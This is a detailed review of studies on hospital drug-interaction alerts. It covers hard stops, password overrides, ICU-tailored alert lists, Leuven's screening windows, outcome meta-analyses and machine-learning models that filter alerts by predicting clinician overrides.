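
Neither the harm the block prevented nor the harm it caused can be estimated reliably. Weingart's team in Boston found harm after about 2.5% of overridden alerts, and at that rate six combinations would cause 0.15 injuries on average. Warfarin with this antibiotic is probably more dangerous than the average pair, though clinicians can test a hospital patient's clotting every day. None of the four patients whose treatment was delayed was injured, but with so few patients the true risk could be anything from zero to about one in two. The case for the block therefore depends on whether a three-day gap in treatment is usually harmless, and it is weakest for the critically ill patient.

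Running the trial to its planned end would have barely improved its ability to detect a change in serious bleeding. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 patients in each group. The two hospitals had around 50 in each group in half a year, so reaching that number would have taken more than twenty years.

The search for delays was also one-sided, because the team looked for delays that the intervention had probably or definitely caused, and hardly any control patient could have met that definition. A pharmacist's call may also lead a clinician to stop a drug that the patient needs. If that happened to one or two control patients, the block would look less harmful by comparison.

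### Requiring a reason instead of a phone call

In the same month, Strom's group began a second trial with a less demanding alert. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues randomised 1,963 clinicians and followed their orders for warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers until December 2007 (*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, 2010). These painkillers can cause stomach bleeding, which warfarin makes harder to stop. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry at Veeva, clinicians in the intervention group had to give a reason for overriding the alert. The control group received the software's standard passive message boxes.

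Requiring a reply to the alert made no detectable difference. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%), which required a reply, and after 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), a result compatible with anything from a modest benefit to a doubling of the odds.

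This result weakens the apparent case for soft stops from the Shanghai hospital, where warnings stopped far more prescriptions than passive reminders did. Strom and colleagues randomised clinicians who were ordering the same drugs, so a difference in the kind of problem cannot explain their result. The comparison is still imperfect because the passive alerts in Philadelphia were message boxes, which may have been more noticeable than a line of text. The trial also had no group without alerts, so the 28% may include many orders that clinicians would have dropped anyway.

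The result fits what Grizzle and colleagues found in the veterans' hospitals, where more than half of the mandatory reasons were blank. A clinician can fill in a box without reconsidering the order. Phoning a pharmacist takes longer and means explaining the order to someone who may disagree, and this requirement greatly changed prescribing in the other Philadelphia trial. But the two trials involved different drugs and control groups, so comparing them does not directly show how much the phone call added.

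### A daily password in Sapporo

Hokkaido University Hospital, a 936-bed hospital in Sapporo, Japan, also made physicians contact a pharmacist, but for every contraindicated pair. Its pharmacists built the knowledge base from drug package inserts, using only the two most serious of the three categories in Japanese inserts. To override an alert, a physician had to get a password from the pharmacy, which generated a new one at random every day, and click a button to give a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues analysed a year of these alerts, from December 2011 to November 2012, in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (2015).

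The 1,449 alerts in the log represented far fewer decisions. Some physicians clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert, discovered that they had cancelled the order, and entered it again. Others cancelled on purpose, then changed their minds, reordered the same drugs and phoned for the password. Counting each set of repeats once reduced the total to 531. Counting each combination of physician, patient and drug pair once over the whole year reduced it to 170, or about one for every three doctors in the hospital.

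Physicians overrode 111 of the 170 alerts (65.3%) and cancelled the order in the other 59. The alerts were few and serious, and each override required contact with the pharmacy, so carelessness and alert fatigue don't explain the overrides well. In 35 cases physicians were combining a statin with a fibrate, two kinds of drug that lower blood fats, and they gave up the combination only 8 times. Many of them had probably decided on it before the alert appeared.

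The drug pair that physicians cancelled most often, ten times, was albumin tannate (for diarrhoea) with an iron supplement, which Nasuhara and colleagues consider low-risk. Physicians cancelled the sleeping pill triazolam with the antifungal voriconazole, which the team considers high-risk, four times.

If the physicians who cancelled, reflected and then reordered had waited more than ten minutes, Strom's team would have counted each of their cancellations as a desired response. Some of the 57% in Philadelphia may therefore have been orders that clinicians had only postponed.

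Nasuhara and colleagues reviewed the patients' records for up to 28 months after the prescriptions and found no incident caused by an overridden interaction. With only 111 overrides, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. They also looked only for incidents involving interactions, so they would not have found a patient who waited days for a drug because a physician never phoned for the password, as happened in Philadelphia.

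The team argues that nobody could have overridden an alert unknowingly, since each physician had to talk to a pharmacist first. This is mostly persuasive, but the system recorded only that the pharmacy had issued a password, not what the physician and pharmacist discussed. If one password worked for the whole day, a physician could also have used it for a second order without another call. Nearly all the physicians clicked "others" when giving a reason, so their answers don't help.

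Nasuhara and colleagues conclude that the password system is useful for safety but may be too much of a burden. They suggest temporarily switching off the alert for a physician who has already overridden it for the same patient and drugs. This would have removed many of the repeats among the 1,449 alerts without affecting a physician's first decision.

### Later reviews of hard stops

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a later review by Yale University researchers of 32 articles on hard stops. Hard stops improved the process of care, such as whether clinicians ordered the right test, in 79% of the studies that measured it. Only half of the studies that measured patients' health found an improvement. TechTarget also gives a figure of 88% for outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with its detailed account. Three of the four studies that compared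 hard stops directly with soft stops favoured hard stops. None of the four compared how often patients were harmed under each.

The review also covers hard stops other than blocked prescriptions. Some are forms that clinicians cannot leave without filling in a field, and these show how people get around a block. At one hospital, clinicians avoided a note template that required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. Physicians who had to complete a pain assessment often took the quickest route through it, even when this left contradictory notes in the patient's record. The equivalent for a blocked drug order would be to enter a false reason. Clinicians in Philadelphia could have claimed to be preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, but that exception was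 used only seven times, so few can have done so.

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. Of these, 58 reported better prescribing, but only about one in seven of the 69 measured patient outcomes. The reviewers list the Philadelphia trial among those that improved prescribing and describe the four delays as unintended consequences without a detrimental outcome. They note that Strom's team did not report calculating how many participants the trial needed. Most of the 69 studies failed most of the reviewers' quality criteria, so the high share of favourable results is weak evidence of how much alerts help.

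### When a block is justified

Strom still sees a use for hard stops, but only in rare situations. The example he gave Reuters Health was an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant patient. Acne treatment can wait if the order is blocked by mistake. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is dangerous enough for a hard stop but does not otherwise qualify, because a few hundred patients a year at two hospitals received both drugs, some of them for good reason, and some could not safely wait for treatment.

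Severity alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to block an interaction. The hospital also has to consider how many patients need the combination and what happens to them during a delay. Sildenafil with a nitrate, which Partners blocked, is a good candidate by both criteria because patients can nearly always postpone the sildenafil. Spinal vincristine is the best candidate because no patient ever needs it.

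When some patients do need both drugs, the process that follows the block matters. Strom thought that a less complicated process might reduce the delays. The software could send each blocked order to the pharmacy as an open request, so that a pharmacist phones the clinician if the clinician does not phone first. This would combine the two halves of the Philadelphia trial, and a distracted resident would no longer be the only person who knew about the order. The extra work for pharmacists might be practical for one drug pair but hardly for hundreds.

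The Yale reviewers recommend that hospitals involve clinicians throughout the design of a hard stop and look carefully for possible harm. In the studies where clinicians accepted hard stops, the researchers mostly credited repeated testing and quick responses to complaints, and in one study they credited the rarity of the alerts. Keeping the alerts rare also seems worthwhile because the pharmacists who answer the calls can approve requests as automatically as physicians dismiss alerts. A pharmacist who gives out the password forty times a day is unlikely to question each order.

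Strom and Schinnar argue that hospitals should test software that changes treatment the way regulators require companies to test drugs, for side effects as well as benefits. They mention that the Leapfrog Group, an employers' organisation that promotes order entry, had asked the US government to make hospitals test and monitor their systems. The design of such a test would matter. In the safety test that Co and colleagues used, none of the invented patients needs the dangerous drug, so the Philadelphia block would have received a full score for this drug pair.

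## Dutch intensive care: fewer alerts, chosen for the ward

The experts in Rotterdam could not agree on any alert to switch off throughout the hospital, so van der Sijs suggested choosing alerts by specialty instead. A decade later she helped plan a trial of this idea in Dutch intensive care units. Specialists would list the drug pairs that matter in intensive care, the software would warn physicians mainly about those pairs, and the researchers would see whether patients received fewer of these combinations.

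Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, explain why intensive care needs its own list of alerts. Patients there take many drugs, and their kidneys or liver often clear them slowly. Between 46% and 90% of these patients receive at least one pair of drugs that might interact, about twice the share on general wards. But staff also watch them continuously and can often deal with a problem early. A warning to monitor blood pressure may help a patient who is about to go home, but not one whose blood pressure is already on a bedside screen. The G-standard, the national database behind Dutch alerts, began in outpatient care and does not account for these differences.

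### Which pairs matter in intensive care

The researchers chose drug pairs from the G-standard by severity and by how often they occurred in intensive care. A panel of hospital pharmacists and intensive care physicians then assessed the pairs using a modified Delphi procedure, in which experts first rate each item in a questionnaire and then meet to discuss it. The panel considered a pair relevant if physicians should always avoid it, or if it called for monitoring beyond what the unit does for every patient. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2020) published the resulting national list in *Improving medication safety in the Intensive Care by identifying relevant drug-drug interactions*. The panel judged 40% of the pairs it assessed not relevant in intensive care, according to Bakker's (2023) doctoral thesis on the project, *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*.

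The definition of relevance probably made agreement easier. Rotterdam's internists and surgeons disagreed about the potassium alert because only the internists measured potassium routinely. Intensivists from different hospitals monitor their patients similarly, so they can agree on whether a drug pair needs extra monitoring. But the list still rests on expert opinion. The researchers acknowledged that the choice of panelists could bias it, and invited some from hospitals outside the trial.

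Even a list made for one kind of ward leaves many alerts. In *Clinically relevant potential drug-drug interactions in intensive care patients*, Bakker, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 103,871 patients and found that only half of the potential interactions were relevant by this standard. Still, 38% of the patients, or about 39,500, had received at least one relevant combination. The most common involved drugs that lengthen the QT interval, the heart drug digoxin, and anti-inflammatory painkillers. The intensive care specialists therefore kept the kind of alert that all 24 people in Rotterdam had wanted to keep.

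### Nine units, one switch at a time

The trial needed units with the same software, so the researchers invited all 12 Dutch units that used a bedside record system called MetaVision. Nine agreed, and the other three were in hospitals about to replace the system. The nine together had 156 beds and about 11,200 admissions a year, and only one was in an academic hospital.

Five of the nine units had already been showing interaction alerts for four to six years. An ordinary trial would have had to switch the alerts off in some of these units to create a control group, which the researchers thought unethical. The ethics board in Philadelphia had also thought it unethical to withhold the block there, before the block turned out to delay treatment.

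They chose a stepped-wedge design instead, in which every unit eventually receives the new software, in random order. In the first month of the ten-month plan, no unit had the new alerts. One unit then switched each month, so all nine had them by the tenth. An independent researcher drew the order. On a chart of units against months, the switches form a staircase, which gives the design its name. The plan gave a total of 45 unit-months with the new alerts and 45 without.

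This arrangement lets researchers compare each unit with itself before the switch, which removes lasting differences between units, such as the kinds of patients they treat. Researchers can also compare units that have switched with units that have not yet done so in the same month. The second comparison matters because the months with the new alerts mostly come later than the months without them. If physicians across the country were becoming more careful with digoxin that year, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the software look responsible for the improvement.

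Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues published the results in the *Lancet* in February 2024 as *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. The study included 9,887 patients admitted between September 2018 and September 2019.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,353 | 5,534 |
| High-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations (average per patient) | 35.6 | 26.2 |

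The raw figures show a fall of 26%, but after adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers put the effect at 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). The raw figure can mislead because the units contributed different numbers of patients to the "before" and "after" columns. For example, a unit full of heart patients might give 50 high-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations and another unit 20, with neither changing its prescribing. If the second unit switches early and the first switches late, most patients in the "after" column come from the low-risk unit, and the average falls although nothing has improved.

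The 12% estimate is therefore the better one. It comes to about four fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations. The interval excludes both zero and the 20% reduction that the researchers had targeted when calculating their sample size. They had based that target on earlier studies of computer-based interventions, in which interactions fell by 15% to 29%. The smaller effect is not surprising, since more than half of the units already had alerts.

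Nine units are too few for a random order to even out all their differences. The researchers also planned to adjust for trends over time only if necessary, because they thought ten months was too short for much to change. If the final model left such trends out, any decline already under way would count towards the 12%.

### What fell by 12%

The trial's main outcome was the number of high-risk combinations that patients received, not the number of patients who were hurt. Many patients can take such a pair safely if staff monitor them, so a fall in combinations does not mean an equal fall in injuries. The protocol also included a search of the records for signs of injury, such as an abnormal laboratory value or an order for an antidote. According to the abstract of Bakker's thesis, tailoring reduced exposure to relevant combinations, improved monitoring and shortened stays in intensive care,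 but the abstract does not mention fewer adverse drug events.

Better monitoring is a useful result because physicians cannot always avoid these pairs. The researchers planned to count a combination as properly handled if the record showed that staff had done what the G-standard recommends, such as recording an electrocardiogram or changing a dose. The override menus in Boston and Medina were less strict, since physicians only had to say they would monitor the patient.

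The shorter stays are harder to interpret. Four fewer combinations per 1,000 administrations could shorten the average stay noticeably only if each avoided combination saved a lot of time. A unit may also discharge patients sooner for reasons unrelated to drugs, such as a shortage of beds.

The trial also combined two changes. The five units that already had alerts lost those that the panel considered irrelevant, while the other four received interaction alerts for the first time. The 12% is an average over both groups, and it would be the same if the new software had made no difference in the five units and had cut combinations by 27% in the other four. In that case the trial would have shown that well-chosen alerts are better than none, but not that removing poor alerts makes physicians pay more attention to the good ones. The researchers had expected this second effect, which depends on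 alert fatigue.

Along with the new software, physicians received on-site training from a researcher, and each unit got two reports comparing its use of interacting drugs with that of the other units. Either the training or the reports could have changed prescribing, just as a pharmacologist's feedback in Rotterdam changed the times at which nurses gave drugs.

The main outcome also does not show whether it was safe to switch off the irrelevant alerts, because it counted only pairs on the high-risk list. It would miss a patient harmed by a pair whose alert had been switched off. The panel had good reason to expect few such cases, because it had dropped pairs that routine monitoring already covers. Each unit could also add or remove an alert during its first month, which gave local physicians a chance to object.

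### Leuven: how long two drugs count as taken together

Hospitals can also make alerts more specific by changing the time window in which the software looks for a second drug. University Hospitals Leuven used to check each new order against everything prescribed within seven days before or after it. If a patient stopped heparin injections on Monday and started an anticoagulant tablet on Tuesday, the software would issue an alert about taking both, although the switch was correct.

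At Leuven, physicians had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override a "very severe" alert. Nearly half of these alerts were for a newer anticoagulant tablet combined with another anticoagulant, usually heparin, and physicians overrode 92% of those, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Their most common reason was that the patient was not taking both drugs.

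The physicians were nearly always right. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of these overrides and found that the patient had orders for both drugs in only 88 cases, about one in 93. But the physicians had written that there was no concurrent treatment in those 88 cases too. Taking two anticoagulants can cause major bleeding, and physicians accepted all 88 of the pharmacists' recommendations. The Leuven team calls this a strong sign of alert fatigue. It is more convincing than an override rate because these physicians had given an untrue reason that they could have checked. Some may have meant to stop the heparin and forgotten, which is a different failure, although reading the alert properly might have reminded them.

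The right window depends on the drugs, how they interact and which one the patient takes first. Heparin injections wear off within about a day, while amiodarone stays in the body for weeks, so seven days can be too long for one pair and too short for another. The hospital therefore set separate windows for some pairs, chosen because they were very common or clinically important. Somebody has to work out each window from the pharmacology, whereas some filters learn from past overrides which alerts to hide.

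*The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction* (2024) compares alerts on 100 randomly chosen days before and after the change, between April 2021 and December 2022. Alerts fell from 9.8 per 100 prescriptions (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 11.1) to 6.3 (5.4 to 7.2). At an average of 5,731 new prescriptions a day, that is 201 fewer alerts a day, a cut of about 36%. The researchers also tested whether the new windows missed real interactions and concluded that they did not.

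Most of the alerts that disappeared were probably less burdensome than the very severe ones. Very severe alerts had averaged about 53 a day in the two years to January 2021, so even if the new windows had removed all of them, the other 148 or so must have come from lower levels. Leuven shows "severe" alerts as pop-ups that need no typed reason, and lists less serious ones on an information bar that doesn't interrupt anyone. Interruptions may therefore have fallen by more or less than the 36% drop in alerts, depending on which levels changed.

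The study also has no comparison hospital, so another change at Leuven during those months could have contributed. This matters less than in the Dutch trial, because narrowing the window removes alerts even if prescribing stays the same.

Specific windows may also make physicians more willing to respond. The Leuven team cites a 2021 study by Muylle and colleagues in which acceptance rose from 6.3% to 25.5% after a system added such windows and information about the patient. As at Bayview, part of that rise could come from removing alerts that nobody would have accepted. That would explain the whole increase only if the system had dropped about three in four alerts without losing any accepted ones.

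A survey at Leuven shows why timing alone will not settle which alerts to keep. It drew only 173 usable replies from 1,631 physicians, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. The alert for two anticoagulants was named least useful by 56 physicians, more than a third of those who answered that question, and most useful by 53. Surgeons made up 30% of those who called it most useful but only 12.5% of those who called it least useful. Some respondents may have been thinking of the false alarms and others of the rare true ones. But Rotterdam's surgeons also wanted to keep alerts that other specialists found pointless. The Dutch intensive care list avoids this disagreement by serving one specialty.

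### Do interaction alerts prevent harm?

The Dutch trial counted drug combinations and the Leuven study counted alerts, but few studies have counted injured patients. The best summary of those that have is *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, by Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025). It covers eight controlled studies, seven of them randomised trials, that compared care with and without interaction checking for 43,413 patients in total.

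Holbrook and colleagues report their pooled results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups. The table converts these to percentages. Of the rates without alerts, the one for deaths is the rate they report, and those for changed orders and harm are assumed for illustration.

| Outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Rate without alerts | Estimated rate with alerts | Range that fits the data |
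|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber changes the order | 2.08 (1.01 to 4.27) | 10% | 19% | 10% to 32% |
| Harm from the targeted interaction | 0.86 (0.56 to 1.34) | 5% | 4.3% | 2.9% to 6.6% |
| Death | 1.94 (0.88 to 4.29) | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.06% to 0.30% |

Prescribers responded to alerts, though the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a tripling of changed orders. The result for harm is not statistically significant, but that does not prove alerts fail to prevent harm. The confidence interval makes it unlikely that alerts halve harm (an odds ratio of about 0.5) or increase it by half. They could still prevent two in five injuries or cause one extra injury for every three that would have happened anyway.

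A realistic benefit would be well inside that range. If harm fell by 12%, as high-risk combinations did in the Dutch trial, a rate of 5% would become 4.4%, an odds ratio of about 0.87. Holbrook and colleagues found almost exactly this odds ratio, but their estimate was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting such a fall would need about 19,500 patients in each group, or 39,000 altogether. The nine Dutch units would take three and a half years to admit that many. A trial that randomised whole units would take even longer, because patients in the same unit resemble one another and so each provides less information. Five of the seven randomised trials in the review assigned patients in groups.

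The effect on prescribing also suggests that the effect on harm should be small. Suppose 1,000 patients are about to receive a dangerous drug pair, which injures 3% of those who take it. Without alerts, prescribers change 100 of the orders, so 900 patients take the pair and 27 are injured. With alerts, they change 188 orders, so 812 patients take the pair and about 24 are injured. The odds of changing an order double, as in the pooled result, but injuries fall by only about a tenth. The proportional fall would be the same if the risk were 1% or 10%. This assumes that prescribers are equally likely to change orders that would cause injury and orders that would not. Alerts would prevent more injuries if they mainly stopped the orders that would have caused them, which is the purpose of tailoring.

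The death rate was twice as high with alerts, but the interval includes no difference, and nobody has shown that any of these deaths came from an alert. If all the patients were in this comparison and the groups were equal in size, there were about 30 deaths with alerts and 15 without. Alerts can do harm, as when the Philadelphia block left four patients without treatment, but chance or differences between the groups seem more likely to explain the doubling. The interval rules out a reduction in deaths of more than about an eighth among the patients studied. Those patients were at very low risk, though. Intensive care units lose far more than one patient in a thousand, so the Dutch trial's patients can't have been part of this comparison.

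One study in the review found that patients with alerts went home three hours earlier. The difference was highly statistically significant, as even a trivial difference will be with enough patients, but Holbrook and colleagues call it minor and possibly irrelevant.

### Why another review is more favourable

Bell and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in the same month, October 2025, finding better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Holbrook and colleagues also found that alerts changed prescribing. The two reviews differ mainly on how much those changes benefit patients, partly because of what each review included.

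Besides interaction alerts, Bell and colleagues counted warnings about doses, allergies, laboratory results and drugs outside the hospital's approved list. In 43 of the studies they could link the result to a particular kind of alert. Dose alerts improved prescribing in 6 of 7 such studies, alerts based on laboratory results in 9 of 11, and interaction alerts in only 5 of 10. The total of 58 is therefore weak evidence about interaction alerts.

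Results also differed by type of study. Fifty of the 56 studies without randomisation (89%) reported better prescribing, but only 8 of the 13 randomised trials did (62%). When a study compares one year with the next, a new guideline or a drug's falling popularity can look like the effect of an alert, and only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal changes. Bell and colleagues also warn that researchers may be more likely to publish favourable results. They could isolate the effect of interaction alerts in only three of the randomised trials. The Dutch trial and the Philadelphia block improved prescribing, and a trial in long-term care found no effect. The Dutch trial was also one of only two in the review that properly concealed the order or group assignments.

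Counting favourable studies is also cruder than pooling their results. A tiny improvement in a study of 50,000 orders counts the same as a large one, and a small trial that misses a real effect counts as a failure. Bell and colleagues reasonably did not pool the results because the studies were too different, so their 84% is the share of studies with favourable results, not a measure of how well alerts work. An earlier review they cite, published in 2017, also counted studies and found a benefit in just over half.

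Eleven of the 69 studies measured patients' health and seven found a benefit, but only two of those seven involved interaction alerts. One was the Dutch trial, which counts as a success because stays in intensive care became shorter. Holbrook and colleagues may have been describing the same result when they called a three-hour reduction possibly irrelevant. The other was the 1999 study of order entry in Boston, which combined interaction alerts with several other checks. The remaining five include studies that found fewer falls, less kidney damage and fewer dangerously long QT intervals.

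Bell and colleagues conclude that better prescribing appears to benefit patients, but they also caution against assuming this, because most of the studies did not measure it. The caution is better supported, at least for interaction alerts. Studies elsewhere also tend to measure prescriptions rather than patient outcomes. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a review of primary and long-term care, includes 14 studies that report errors per patient, but only two that report hospital admissions and two that report deaths. Five studies made harm their main outcome.

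Bell and colleagues single out the study of kidney damage as compelling. Its alerts were passive, as were those in three other studies that reported better prescribing. These results are hard to reconcile with those from the Shanghai hospital, where passive reminders changed almost nothing. None of the four studies was a randomised trial. But an alert about a patient's failing kidneys gives the physician new information about that patient, whereas an interaction alert usually repeats a fact about two drugs.

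## Statistical and language models that filter alerts

For both the Dutch intensive care list and Leuven's time windows, experts had to decide when an alert was worth showing for each drug pair. Software can do some of that work by learning from hospital records. Some models flag orders that are unusual for a patient's condition, and others predict which alerts physicians will override so that the hospital can hide them. Language models can use a patient's notes to assess whether a warning applies.

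Few hospitals were using such models by 2023. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten hospital studies published up to May 2023. Only two of the ten models were in use, and none of the studies tested its model on another hospital's data. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) has since reported an external validation of a system for reviewing prescriptions.

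### Orders that do not fit the patient

Outlier detection software learns from past records what physicians usually order for patients in a given condition and flags orders that depart from it, so it needs no list of dangerous drug pairs. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes an early version, which estimated the probability that a physician would place each kind of order, given the patient's laboratory results, drugs and procedures. The order's score was 1 minus that probability. If physicians continued the anticoagulant heparin in only 3 of 100 comparable patients, continuing it would score 0.97. The software scored the order again on the next day's record and kept the lower of the two scores, so an order that new results had made reasonable would not trigger an alert.

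In a test on heart surgery patients, a panel of 15 critical care experts judged 222 of the alerts. The share of true alerts ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the most unusual orders.

Segal and colleagues (2019) tested MedAware, a commercial outlier-detection system, on an internal medicine ward at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware ran on top of the hospital's older rule-based software. The study covered 78,017 orders for 3,160 patients. The percentages below come from Graafsma and colleagues, and the counts are estimates that assume both alert rates apply to all 78,017 orders.

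| | Older rules | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered an alert | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| Alerts that were clinically relevant | 16% | 85% |
| Alerts that changed an order | 5.3% | 43% |
| Estimated alerts | 28,900 | 310 |
| Estimated relevant alerts | 4,600 | 265 |
| Estimated changed orders | 1,500 | 135 |

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 account of the project, credits MedAware with over eight times as many prescribing changes as the older software, but this is true only per alert. In total, the older software probably changed about eleven times as many orders, with 19 alerts for each change compared with a little over two for MedAware. MedAware therefore looks like a good addition to the rules but not a replacement for them. If the hospital had kept only MedAware, physicians would have avoided nearly all the interruptions but lost most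 of the relevant warnings.

About 60% of MedAware's alerts came after the drug was prescribed, when a change in the patient's condition, such as a fall in blood pressure, made it unsuitable. The older software could not produce these alerts because it checked a drug only when a physician ordered it. In a separate Boston study of 10,668 MedAware alerts, the existing software would have missed 68.2%, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample clinically valid.

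The Israeli study had no control ward, and staff on the study ward rated the alerts themselves. A physician who has just changed an order because of an alert is likely to rate that alert as useful. The study counted changed orders but did not compare how many patients were harmed.

Outlier detection also misses common mistakes. If physicians on the wards start captopril at too high a dose in patients on a diuretic, as most residents did in van der Sijs's simulation, a model trained on their orders would treat the excessive dose as normal and might flag the correct one. The method is much better suited to rare slips, such as the 38-fold overdose in San Francisco, than to interactions, because the drug pairs that cause the most alerts are ones physicians often prescribe.

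### Predicting which alerts physicians will override

Other models leave the rules in place and filter the alerts they produce. Liu, Kawamoto and colleagues (2022) trained several models on medication alerts from an American university hospital, using the clinician's response to each alert as the label. The most successful model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, estimated the chance that a clinician would accept an alert. The team chose a cut-off that would hide every alert with less than a 6% estimated chance of acceptance and keep at least 99% of the accepted alerts.

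On test data, this filter would have hidden 294,871 alerts (54.1%), of which clinicians had accepted 430. These figures imply that the acceptance rate for displayed alerts would have risen from about 9% to 19% with no change in clinicians' behavior. The filter would have hidden one accepted alert in every 686, whereas the Bayview hospital in Baltimore probably lost one in every 66 when it switched off a whole severity level. By this measure, a model that uses the details of each case is about ten times as selective as a cut by severity. The comparison is rough, because the hospitals and their alerts differed and the 2022 filter was never put into use.

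A black-box model is difficult to fit into software that runs on written rules, and staff cannot see why it hides an alert. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, therefore used a model to suggest changes to the rules. They used 2,991,823 alerts of 139 kinds from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee in 2019 and 2020, most of them reminders rather than interaction alerts. Clinicians had accepted 12.3%. The model's area under the curve was 0.919, meaning it would rank a random accepted alert above a random unaccepted one 92% of the time. Its accuracy of 91.2% is less impressive, since predicting that clinicians would accept no alerts would have been right 87.7% of the time.

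The team then extracted if-then rules from the models, such as "if the patient is in a hospice, the clinician is unlikely to accept the breast screening alert". They kept a rule only if clinicians had declined more than 98% of the alerts it covered and it passed several other statistical tests. That left 1,727 suggestions. Staff had already made 76 of the suggested changes in whole or in part, and clinicians endorsed another 20 in interviews. These 96 suggestions would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3%.

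Two housekeeping alerts account for 92% of that reduction. One reminds staff to mark an arriving patient as being in bed, and the other warns that the list of drugs the patient takes at home is incomplete. The suggestion closest to an interaction alert was to hide a warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers in pregnancy on the postpartum ward, where patients have already given birth. The hospital had independently made the same change in August 2020.

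The overlap with staff decisions is good evidence that the method finds sensible exclusions. It also means that the model's own contribution was only 20 suggestions. Vanderbilt had run a six-month clean-up of its alerts with 28 clinicians, and Liu and colleagues expect a larger benefit at hospitals without the staff for such reviews. But those hospitals would also have fewer people to reject the bad suggestions, and most of the 1,727 were not among the helpful ones. (Some 702 of them concerned situations that no longer produced alerts by 2023, so the true success rate is better than 96 in 1,727.)

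The Vanderbilt researchers also tried language models on the same task. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes ChatGPT's suggestions for improving alerts. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarise the comments that clinicians typed when overriding. A chatbot that proposes exclusions from general medical knowledge does not reproduce the hospital's own habits, but it may have too little information about the hospital's workflow. Comments provide more information than clicks, but only if clinicians write them, and prescribers in the veterans' hospitals often did not.

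### When the model learns a habit

One of the rejected Vanderbilt suggestions concerned an alert that a patient had screened positive for suicidal thoughts and needed immediate assessment. The model proposed hiding it from clinicians logged in under a psychiatric consultation service, because they seldom accepted it. The clinicians interviewed called this wrong because the login department has no bearing on whether the patient needs an assessment, and they thought the pattern might show a need to retrain the staff. The model's prediction was probably accurate, but its training data had no information about what the consultation clinicians should have done, only what they did.

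An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with a drug interaction. Suppose that a hospital's software issues 1,000 alerts about ACE inhibitors with diuretics, and that chart reviewers would find a lower starting dose necessary in 50 cases. Physicians, who have learned that this alert is usually pointless, respond as follows:

| Patient's situation | Alerts | Order changed | Alert overridden |
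|---|---|---|---|
| Dose already safe | 950 | 10 (1.1%) | 940 |
| Lower dose needed | 50 | 2 (4%) | 48 |

A filter that hides every alert with less than a 6% chance of acceptance would hide all 1,000 of these alerts. If clinicians accepted 1,200 alerts of all kinds in the same period, the filter would hide only 12 of those, or 1%, and still meet a target of keeping 99%. The 48 dangerous overrides would count as correct predictions, because clinicians did override those alerts. According to the charts, however, the filter would hide all 50 alerts that mattered.

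Hiding the alert does not immediately harm those 48 patients, whose physicians would have dismissed it anyway. But it makes the failure permanent, because nobody has a reason to rewrite the alert or limit it to the dangerous cases, and the log records no new responses for retraining the model. The risk is greatest where clinicians' habits are worst, as with the warnings of large overdoses that prescribers dismissed in the study by Kirkendall and colleagues.

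### Better labels, protected pairs and silent testing

The most direct remedy is to train the model on chart reviewers' verdicts, like those of the Boston group, instead of clicks. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 scoping review, includes a model that learned from 3,047 expert-labelled samples and found 80% of the cases the experts had marked. Such labels take a lot of work to collect because relevant alerts are rare. Reviewers in Seoul found 28 relevant alerts among 382, and at that rate a team would need to read about 6,800 charts to collect 500 relevant alerts. The model would also learn the reviewers' criteria, which differ between studies.

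Recommendations that staff make in their daily work take less effort to collect. Balestra and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Graafsma and colleagues, trained a model on past recommendations to pick out orders for pharmacists to check. It flagged 99% of the orders that needed an intervention, but only 9% of the orders it flagged needed one. It cleared 37% of the orders that didn't need an intervention, so pharmacists would still have had to check most orders.

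Patient outcomes are a difficult target for training these models, even though the alerts exist to prevent harm, because harm is rare, charts often omit it, and good care can hide the danger of a drug combination. Suppose that physicians who combine warfarin with an interacting antibiotic nearly always lower the warfarin dose and order extra clotting tests. Few of their patients bleed, so a model trained on bleeding would rate the combination as safe and hide the alert that may have prompted the tests. To avoid this error, researchers would need to know what would have happened without the extra care, which a log of past cases does not show.

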